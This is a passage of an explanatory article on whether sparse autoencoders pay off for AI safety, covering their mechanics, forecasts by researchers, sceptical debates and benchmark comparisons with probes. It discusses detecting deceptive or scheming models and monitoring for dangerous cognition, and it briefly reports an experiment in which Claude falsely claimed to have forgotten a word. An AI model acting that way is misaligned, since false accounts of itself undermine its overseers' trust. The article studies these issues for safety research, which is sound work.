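# Forecasting which interpretability research will pay off for AI safety

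## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was the bet on it?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Developers design a language model's training process, but training sets the billions of numbers that govern the model's behaviour, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the mechanisms behind the behaviour. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers hope to use that knowledge to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modify their internal workings, and predict how they will act in untested situations.

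Laboratories and outside funders must choose among research methods years before anyone can tell which will make AI safer. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a well-documented case of such a choice. Experiments on small models made it popular in 2023, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind made it a priority in 2024. Simpler methods beat it in several direct comparisons in 2025, and researchers have since found narrower uses for it.

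### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The list may hold 512 numbers in a very small model and many thousands in a large one. In some layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. The obvious way to read the activation would be to find out what each neuron stands for, such as cats or legal language.

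This rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In a well-known vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recalls a 2020 count in which the neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. A neuron with several unrelated meanings is poor evidence of whether a model is deceiving its user.

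*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible reason. Suppose a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A model that uses these can store more concepts than it has neurons. When one concept is active, others whose directions overlap with it then look slightly active too. This interference seldom does harm, because most concepts are absent most of the time. Few sentences are about cats, contract law and Korean grammar at once. This explanation is called the superposition hypothesis, and some researchers challenged it in 2026.

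Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data to show that superposition can happen. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. In experiments like this, the networks began to store extra features at overlapping angles as the features became rarer. The team said it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

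Superposition is only one proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by training models in which very few neurons could fire at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that word correctly and splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss (the prediction error that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the four situations, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings. After this, the team stopped trying to train models without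 polysemantic neurons and focused on decomposing models that were already trained.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate, shallow network that learns from the activations of the model under study. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a longer list of numbers f:

f = ReLU(E x + a)

Here E is a table of learned weights, a is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of f are the latents. None of them can be negative, and after training nearly all of them are zero for any given token. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

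x̂ = D f + b

Each latent has its own column in the table D, which gives the latent's direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a fixed offset b. Many papers call the latents "features". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer "latents" because it distinguishes the unit the SAE has learned from the concept researchers hope it represents.

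Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every bit of latent activity at a price λ that the researcher sets. (The columns of D keep a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the columns.)

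A toy example shows what the two terms do. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three latents, for cats, contracts and Korean text, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same three directions, all the offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). Some other ways to describe the same activation give the following results.

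| Latents (cats, contracts, Korean) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The three directions cancel out, so adding one unit to every latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Only the penalty makes "cats" a better description than "a lot of cats, some contracts and some Korean". The last row shows a side effect called shrinkage, where the loss falls a little further if the SAE sets the cats latent below its true value. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues corrected this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of how strongly. Lieberum and colleagues used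 a later design that penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values, and sets a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

The toy case also shows that the method depends on sparsity. If cats and contracts are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), the encoder outputs 1 for each instead of 2, and the reconstruction is half the size of the original activation. Recovering three quantities from two numbers is impossible in general, but it becomes possible when few of the three are present at once.

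SAE training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so the latents have to be labelled afterwards. A person can name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. For thousands of latents, a language model writes a description of each from such examples, then uses only that description to predict where the latent will be active in new text. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) listed the first five latents from one layer, rather than choosing which to show. Of these, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

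### Probes and steering

Two tools that took fewer resources already existed. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier for a single property. A researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, then finds a direction that separates the two groups. A 2026 explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with three neurons whose average activation on cat-related text is (0.8, 0, 0.35). The probe measures how far a new activation points in that direction. It can find only properties that someone has already thought of and can illustrate with examples.

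Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, which shifts the output towards whatever that direction represents. The direction can come from a probe, from the difference between two sets of examples, or from an SAE latent. SAEs therefore compete with probes at detection and with other sources of directions at steering. Lieberum and colleagues point out that SAEs, unlike probes and steering vectors, can be very expensive and difficult to train.

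The extra money was supposed to let researchers start with the parts of a network and ask what each one does. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from starting with a concept and looking for the part that matches it. Only the first approach can find a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

SAEs belong to a family of methods called sparse dictionary learning, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to model how biological neurons respond to natural images. In an interim report, Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried the autoencoder version on a one-layer language model, and two groups then took it up in parallel.

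Cunningham and colleagues published first, in September 2023. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their latents got better interpretability scores than individual neurons, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents showed little improvement.

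Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed on 4 October with a much longer study of a much smaller model, which had one layer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron did anything similar. A team member scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. When the team replaced the neurons' output with the 4,096-latent SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. With the largest SAE, it kept 94.5%.

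These results were strong, but they came from a model too small to raise safety concerns, and it was unclear whether they would hold at scale. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the announcement that accompanied the study, called this kind of interpretability one of the company's "longest-term research bets on AI safety". It added that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models looked like "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues calculated that even for one layer of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain.

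Both leading teams went ahead with SAEs. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said in a 2024 progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. That year it trained gated SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model at the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token in each, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

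One latent, which became famous, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Other latents responded to deception, power-seeking, flattery, security holes in code and the development of biological weapons. In one test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely claimed that it had. When they raised a latent for inner conflict to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it.

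Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. Claude could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them. They suspected that they were short of a full inventory by orders of magnitude, and that getting one with current methods would take far more computing power than training Claude had. In a small comparison, they also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find the latents. They could not interpret the probes' directions, and in most cases steering with them failed even where steering with the latents had worked. They warned that this result applied to cases with very few examples and did not show that probes were useless in general.

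Outsiders could not build on this work directly because Claude's weights are private. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for open models. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The project used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Google later released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Astral Codex Ten estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into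 the field in those years.

### The bet as a chain of assumptions

Nobody wrote the bet down in one place, but the hopes in these papers imply a chain of five assumptions that build on one another. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The most ambitious safety uses need nearly all five, but some uses need fewer. For example, one can steer a model with a single well-understood latent, without an inventory of the rest.

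1. *Concepts are sparse directions.* Each concept in a model has its own direction, and only a few are active at a time. In that case the contents of a model form a list that somebody could, in principle, read to the end. Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list so that they could rule things out. They hoped to show, for instance, that no feature to do with deception takes part in certain of the model's computations.

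2. *SAEs recover those directions.* The latents match the concepts that the model itself uses, as opposed to patterns in the text or by-products of the training method. Latents could then serve as gauges and controls. Bricken and colleagues hoped to watch a network for one particular latent and to change behaviour predictably by turning latents up or down. Lieberum and colleagues hoped to detect and fix hallucinations, and to debug behaviour that nobody had expected.

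3. *People or models can label the latents.* With millions of them, most labels have to come from other models. The use in view was an audit in plain words. A reviewer would read what a model had represented while it produced an answer, and might notice a problem that no one had thought to test for, the "unknown unknowns" of Elhage and colleagues.

4. *The labels are complete enough to find dangerous cognition.* An alarm for deception gives little assurance if deception can run through latents that nobody has found or named. Templeton and colleagues hoped to know reliably whether a model was lying, and to detect and stop help with biological weapons. They also hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", an independent check on whether a model that behaved well in training would go on doing so in use. A developer could then cite the result when arguing that a system was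 safe to release.

5. *All this beats cheaper tools.* A probe for deception needs examples of deception, and for the most worrying kinds there may be none to collect. The hope was that an SAE, having learned its latents without labels, would pick up such dangers from a few examples or from none, and would give finer control over behaviour than steering directions from other sources.

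## What would count as a payoff, and what did people forecast?

The last of the five assumptions behind the bet on SAEs, that they would beat cheaper tools, matters most to a funder choosing between methods. Few people estimated its probability in advance. People who argued over whether interpretability would "work" often had different results in mind, from a correct description of one neuron to a guarantee that a model isn't deceiving its users.

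### Five levels of result

In October 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who has repeatedly criticized how the field tests its tools, proposed a scale that separates these results.

1. *Pontification.* Researchers look at some results, state a hypothesis, and declare that they have interpreted the model.
2. *Basic science.* They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds.
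3. *Toy and streetlight demonstrations.* They use an interpretability tool for a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or on a case chosen because the tool works there. (The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there.)
4. *Useful engineering.* They show convincingly that the tool does a useful task better than other machine learning techniques, or does one that the others can't.
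5. *Net safety benefit.* They show that the tool is competitive and that it also does more to reduce risk than to make AI more capable.

Casper put the Golden Gate Bridge version of Claude at level 3. He found it impressive, but Anthropic had chosen what to edit after seeing which latents were available. He put work by Marks and colleagues (2024) near the top of the same level. They used SAEs to remove a known gender bias from a small model without needing labels that separated gender from the property of interest. He put a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues at the bottom of level 4. They extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. He thought nothing had reached level 5.

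A payoff for AI safety, meaning a use in safety work that does something better or with fewer resources than the alternatives, therefore starts at level 4. But not every level-4 result is a payoff for safety, since Casper's best example was about chess. Level 5 is much harder to observe. Casper expected mechanistic tools to favour defenders, because removing a capability should be easier than adding one. He had little confidence, though, that laboratories would use the tools only for safety, and he thought outsiders would struggle to monitor how they were used. If so, it might never be clear whether a forecast about level 5 was right.

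A forecast can be checked only if it specifies the level of payoff. Suppose someone had predicted in 2023 that SAEs would prove useful for AI safety. By May 2024, a supporter could have called the forecast correct because researchers had found latents for deception and biological weapons in Claude, while a critic could have called it wrong because SAEs had no competitive use.

A test for payoff also has to name a baseline. The gender bias result looked like strong evidence for SAEs until researchers found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well on the task. The experiment was sound, but the task was easier than it had seemed, so success on it was weaker evidence for SAEs. Elegant theory arguably deserves credit too, even before anyone has found a use for it, though a comment on *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* points out that plenty of very elegant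 mathematical structures aren't useful for anything.

The third requirement is a date. Casper made forecasts about a laboratory's "next paper", and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that this depends on what a team considers a publishable unit of work. Shah wrote that if his colleagues got a good result on any one item in Casper's list, they would probably publish it by itself. He recommended asking what would happen by a given date.

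### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Casper listed ten things that the company's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. On the day the paper came out, he judged it against the list in a post, *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). The table gives his predictions in plainer words and includes the rival method he wanted SAEs to beat, where he named one.

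| Prediction | Rival method | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People look at the inputs that activate latents and judge whether they make sense | – | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers pick latents that look interpretable and turn them up or down | – | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | – | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning the model cheaply through the SAE's latents | LoRA, a standard cheap fine-tuning method | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
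| Running the model through the SAE so that it loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | Non-sparse autoencoder; distillation | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | Screening the training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | – | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Flagging abnormal inputs, such as jailbreaks, by their high reconstruction error | Non-sparse autoencoder | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
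| Making the model more robust by training it under disturbances to its latents | – | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Editing arbitrary behaviours, not ones chosen after looking at the latents | – | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The last column is used to calculate the Brier score, the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the probability p given to each prediction and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Casper's ten squared differences add up to 0.2226, which gives a score of about 0.022. Somebody who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

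The score uses squared errors to reward honesty. If an event has probability q, a forecaster who says p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. For an event with a 20% chance, the expected penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 20%, 0.20 for a forecast of 0%, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

A score of 0.022 is excellent, but it makes the forecast look better than it was. Casper noted at the time that earlier papers had already done things like the first three, and that the other seven were the kind that could show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. So the rule "Anthropic will repeat familiar types of demonstration and won't beat any baselines" would have scored a perfect zero. The seven failures also had a common cause, since a team that doesn't compare its SAEs with rival methods can't achieve most of them, however good the SAEs are. In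 effect Casper made closer to two predictions than ten, and they were about what one team would choose to publish within a few weeks.

Casper was more interested in a second score, which grades the paper instead of the forecaster. The paper earns 1 − p for each thing it did and loses p for each thing it didn't do, so its score is the number of successes minus the number expected. The ten probabilities add up to 3.74, and the paper did three of the ten things, so it scored 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Casper concluded that it had underperformed his expectations, although he called it "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights".

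That conclusion is weak. If the ten items were independent, the number of successes would typically have differed from 3.74 by about one, so a shortfall of 0.74 is unremarkable. Casper's probabilities also implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven harder things would happen, and a higher chance if the items tend to fail together.

A different judgement call could have made the paper's score positive. Casper counted the discovery of safety-relevant latents as a proof of concept for a useful task, but said it "definitely" didn't count as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because nobody had shown that the method was competitive. Counting it as both would have given the paper 4 − 3.74 = +0.26, while counting it as neither would have given −1.74.

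One reader asked whether steering Claude with latents already counted as a practical task, since directions learned without labels might avoid some failures of ordinary safety training. Casper answered that Anthropic had chosen edits that were easy to find and hadn't compared them with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. He would have preferred that the team choose a list of edits in advance and then attempt them with SAEs. He granted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because SAEs need so much computing power up front.

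Another commenter looked at the latent for AI risk and found that it was only weakly active on some text plainly about AI risk. If this is common, a monitor that raises an alarm above some threshold of activity will miss cases. The commenter also complained that the paper had no benchmarks, such as whether turning down the flattery latents improved scores on tests for flattery, and that it compared its method with others only in a short passage in the appendix.

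Others defended Anthropic's priorities. One wrote that whether SAEs work at all on large models was an important open question, and that independent researchers could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. That seems right, and it shows a limit of Casper's second score, which gives no credit to a result that helps researchers decide what to do next but has no competitive use.

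Casper also suspected that Anthropic's interpretability work might serve partly as "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look responsible. He cited a policy memo that described the black-box problem as solved. Commenters traced this claim to the venture capital firm a16z and blamed the firm, since Anthropic had been clear about how much work remained. Casper agreed that their points were basically fair but thought sweeping statements in Anthropic's papers had caused some of the misunderstanding.

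A year of research is a fairer test than one paper. On the play-money prediction site Manifold, 18 people traded on *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The accomplishments had to happen publicly by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved NO. Its creator presumed that the threshold had not been reached, and invited anyone who disagreed to make the case before the market closed. Three of the ten had already happened, so a YES needed at least five of the remaining seven. Under Casper's probabilities, the chance of that is below one in a thousand if the items are treated as independent. Those probabilities were for a single paper, and a year of work by everyone should do better, but the threshold was still so high that a NO was likely whether or not SAEs were becoming useful. Funders would have learned more from a market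 on whether at least one of the seven would happen.

### The case against interpretability in 2023

The most thorough sceptical forecast, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, predates the SAE papers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught at AI safety bootcamps, posted it in August 2023, a month before Cunningham and colleagues published. It answers Neel Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce risk. Segerie said he had erred towards making his claims too strong so that readers could dispute particular points.

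His central claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he thought it far more likely that the team had found it by ordinary prompting than by interpretability alone. This is close to a checkable forecast because it includes a task and a rival method, but it has no date.

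Segerie was most confident in his criticism of the most ambitious version of the bet, which its supporters call enumerative safety. They hope to rule out dangers by listing all of a model's features, and he thought this was "doomed from the start". He argued that a feature isn't dangerous in itself, since a unit that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. The properties that matter, such as the ability to hack or an awareness of being tested, are high-level behaviours made of many harmless parts. A model's awareness of its situation might include knowing the date, its location and its user's needs, and removing that knowledge would make it less useful. Deception could also arise from the interaction between parts, or between the model and its environment, rather than from any single part. He added that researchers had already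 automated the labelling of neurons in vision models, and that this hadn't changed how anyone made those models safer.

If this is right, even an SAE that perfectly recovered and labeled a model's concepts wouldn't rule out deception. The argument is much weaker against modest uses. A latent that often activates when a model is lying would be useful even if its inactivity proved nothing.

Segerie preferred to keep models in a state where nobody needs to look inside them. He expected that the first systems of roughly human ability would have to write out their reasoning to form a dangerous plan, and that reading this text would be far easier than decoding activations. In one of the few numerical forecasts in the debate, he put the chance of this at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, put it at 20%.

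He also worried that interpretability was drawing people away from other safety work. At ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability, and by his account interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as other hackathons. He still wanted some people to work on it, but he objected to the share of talent it took and to the habit of judging its results more leniently than results in other fields.

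Segerie also doubted that anyone could gain radically new knowledge by looking inside a network, citing an earlier study of AlphaZero that had found only chess concepts people already knew. Later in 2023, Schut and colleagues found chess ideas in AlphaZero that were new to experts, a result Casper ranked above all other interpretability work. These ideas may fall short of "radically new knowledge", but they are the kind of discovery Segerie thought unlikely.

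### Greenblatt and Shlegeris against Nanda

In December 2023, two months after Anthropic's first large SAE study, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues tried to find out where they disagreed in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, took the sceptical side, and Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, took the hopeful side. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated.

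The two sides agreed on a good deal. Nanda accepted that mechanistic interpretability wasn't yet useful for anything outside interpretability. The sceptics accepted that it was a reasonable bet for some resources, and were willing to support it for a while even if other methods did better, provided someone eventually compared them. The sceptics wanted each project to have either a worked-out account of how it would help or a practical task on which people could see it improve, and they worried about work that had neither.

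The main dispute was over how much of a model researchers have to explain. They can test an explanation by replacing part of a model with what the explanation predicts and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. A score of 0% means the replacement does no better than a crude substitute, such as the part's average output. Nanda cited 77% for one well-studied component of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 30% to 40% for a more specific explanation. He regarded this as the best example available.

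Greenblatt thought the threshold for large models was about 99%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a program that predicts words only from how common they are has an error of 7, that GPT-3.5 has 2.1, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, has 2.0. The gap between that program and GPT-4 is 5, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 0.1, or 2% of it. An explanation that recovers 90% of the larger gap leaves an error of 2.5, which is worse than GPT-3.5. It may therefore cover grammar, common facts and everything else that weaker models have also learned, but miss whatever makes the stronger model dangerous. Even the 94.5% that Anthropic had reported for its one-layer model would fall short of that threshold, and that figure measured reconstruction, which doesn't require anyone to understand the latents.

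Nanda called the point compelling but didn't accept the threshold. He thought that a stronger model gets a few crucial things right that the weaker one gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so one might study those cases directly. He also suspected that some of the missing performance reflected clumsy experiments. Replacing one part of a network gives the other parts inputs that didn't occur in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. The sceptics saw no grounds for assuming this, since the explanation being tested could be wrong. In a comment on the exchange, the researcher John Wentworth sided with Greenblatt on precision, but argued that one can make progress without explaining everything, because a finding that a few variables almost fully determine some others rules out many possible mechanisms.

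Shlegeris backed a direct test of Nanda's hope. The test is to find an explanation that recovers 80% of the difference between a large model and a small one on a task that only the large one can do. He and Greenblatt expected Nanda's students to fail, and Nanda wasn't very optimistic either. This is a good forecasting question because the sides could agree on what would count as success, and the result would help them decide whether to continue.

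The sceptics went further on deception. Scheming could hide in whatever remained unexplained, and even translating the whole model into a huge readable program might not reveal whether it was scheming, because harmless-looking parts can interact in unforeseen ways. A detector of scheming is also hard to check in advance. Deceptive models that researchers build to test it may be easier to catch than real ones, or harder if the builders are free to optimise against the detector. The sceptics concluded that, even if the field did well, its evidence was unlikely to cut the odds of deception by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would lower a 20% suspicion to about 2.4%, which would be valuable but probably not enough by itself to clear a very powerful system for release. Nanda was pessimistic about enumerative safety too, and guessed that it would need something like 99.9%.

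Catching deception looked easier than ruling it out. One participant imagined asking a model an innocent question and seeing its units for murder and deception activate. A sceptic replied that one could train a probe for this without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Another participant agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, but expected to trust an SAE latent somewhat more, if anybody could find one. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels partly tested this disagreement in a project that Nanda supervised. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that their SAE-based probes did not consistently beat baselines in difficult conditions.

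The group ended with a list of projects, such as explaining why a model refuses a request or why a jailbreak works, or determining whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A sceptic said that success on any of these would be shocking and very impressive if it were defined strictly. For refusals, that meant making strong predictions that nobody could have made otherwise, such as by constructing requests that look innocent but make the model refuse. By the end of the exchange, the participants had not agreed on a single question whose answer would change their minds. The refusal project went ahead, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues published a fairly clean way to control refusals by changing a model's activations along a single direction. Casper placed this result at level 3.

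### Looking for optimistic forecasts

Optimists wrote a great deal, but few of their forecasts can be scored. Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, described its aims in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He presented them as aspirations that might become possible if researchers could overcome superposition, and he attached no probabilities. A year later, after the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, he told the New York Times that many challenges remained but that the scariest one "no longer seems like a roadblock" (quoted by a commenter on *EIS XIII*). By July, he was writing about "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah was reporting real progress on the first two or three links of the chain, but these remarks gave little indication of whether SAEs would beat a probe.

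Other supporters argued for the field as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts wrote that AI urgently needs scientific theories, much as structural engineers need models of wind shear. He accepted that people can reasonably doubt any particular new theory. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, wrote in *On optimism for interpretability* that it expects the new science to provide ways to use computing power that predictably improve alignment. Both claims could be true even if every SAE project fails, so they don't help a funder choose between methods.

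The best-known target with a date came in April 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argued that people can steer AI's development even if they can't stop it. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported that he set the company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. This is a goal rather than a probability estimate, and it is unclear what counts as "most problems" or whether the deadline is the start or the end of the year. The goal also lacks a baseline, so a laboratory could meet it largely through ordinary testing. Within weeks, Nanda responded in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He criticised the idea that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and acknowledged that he used to believe it.

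Prediction markets supply dates, but mostly for questions at other levels. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) used a list of research questions that Nanda had published in December 2022. Twelve had work on them in July 2023 and 29 by the start of 2025, so the market resolved at 14%. A problem counted once somebody had worked on it, so the market measured activity. Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* specified its models and statistical test and attracted two traders, but it concerned how easily people can understand latents, not whether latents are useful. For Manifold's *Is superposition true?*, the creator planned to decide the answer by poll.

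The largest of these markets, with 789 traders, is about basic science. Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* will resolve YES if someone finds something inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, will decide the outcome by his own judgement. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower wouldn't count, because programmers could already represent such facts by hand. Traders put the chance at 26% in May 2026. A YES would be a major discovery at level 2, but it wouldn't necessarily make any model safer.

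The question closest to one a funder would ask came from a prediction market that Nanda opened in 2024. Traders bet on whether, within a year, somebody would use SAEs or another form of dictionary learning to beat the baselines on a downstream task. A downstream task meant one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. In October 2024 the market stood at 63%. Despite his criticism, Casper thought that was surprisingly low and advised betting on YES.

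He was more cautious about particular uses. In a new list of eight predictions for the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, he gave a 60% chance that it would show SAEs finding and fixing a known kind of harmful behaviour as well as fine-tuning or unlearning methods could. In May he had given 25% to a similar prediction, which compared SAEs with data screening instead. He gave none of the other seven more than 20%. They included detecting anomalies and finding new attacks on a model, each judged against established methods.

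## How did sparse autoencoders do against simpler methods?

In October 2024, traders were betting on whether SAEs would beat simpler methods, but few people had run the comparison. Several teams did so over the next six months, and SAEs lost most of the time. Linear probes beat them at detection, ordinary prompting beat them at steering, and a form of fine-tuning beat them at removing knowledge.

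### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known test on 26 March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with a problem as hard as catching a deceptive model. So they looked for a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot, including disguised ones.

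The chatbot was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the team read its activations at layer 20. The team used 4,046 requests for training, 1,014 for validation, and 3,850 for a harder out-of-distribution test, whose requests came from different sources than the training ones. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. The team also made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. The jailbreaks and the methods of making requests harmless in the out-of-distribution test did not appear in training.

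The team hoped SAEs would have an advantage on unfamiliar data. It didn't expect them to win on familiar data, because a probe learns from labels for exactly the property in question. An ordinary, dense linear probe puts a weight on every number in the activation, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless training texts. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and each has its own latent, a probe limited to a handful of latents should find those concepts and have little room to pick up accidental differences.

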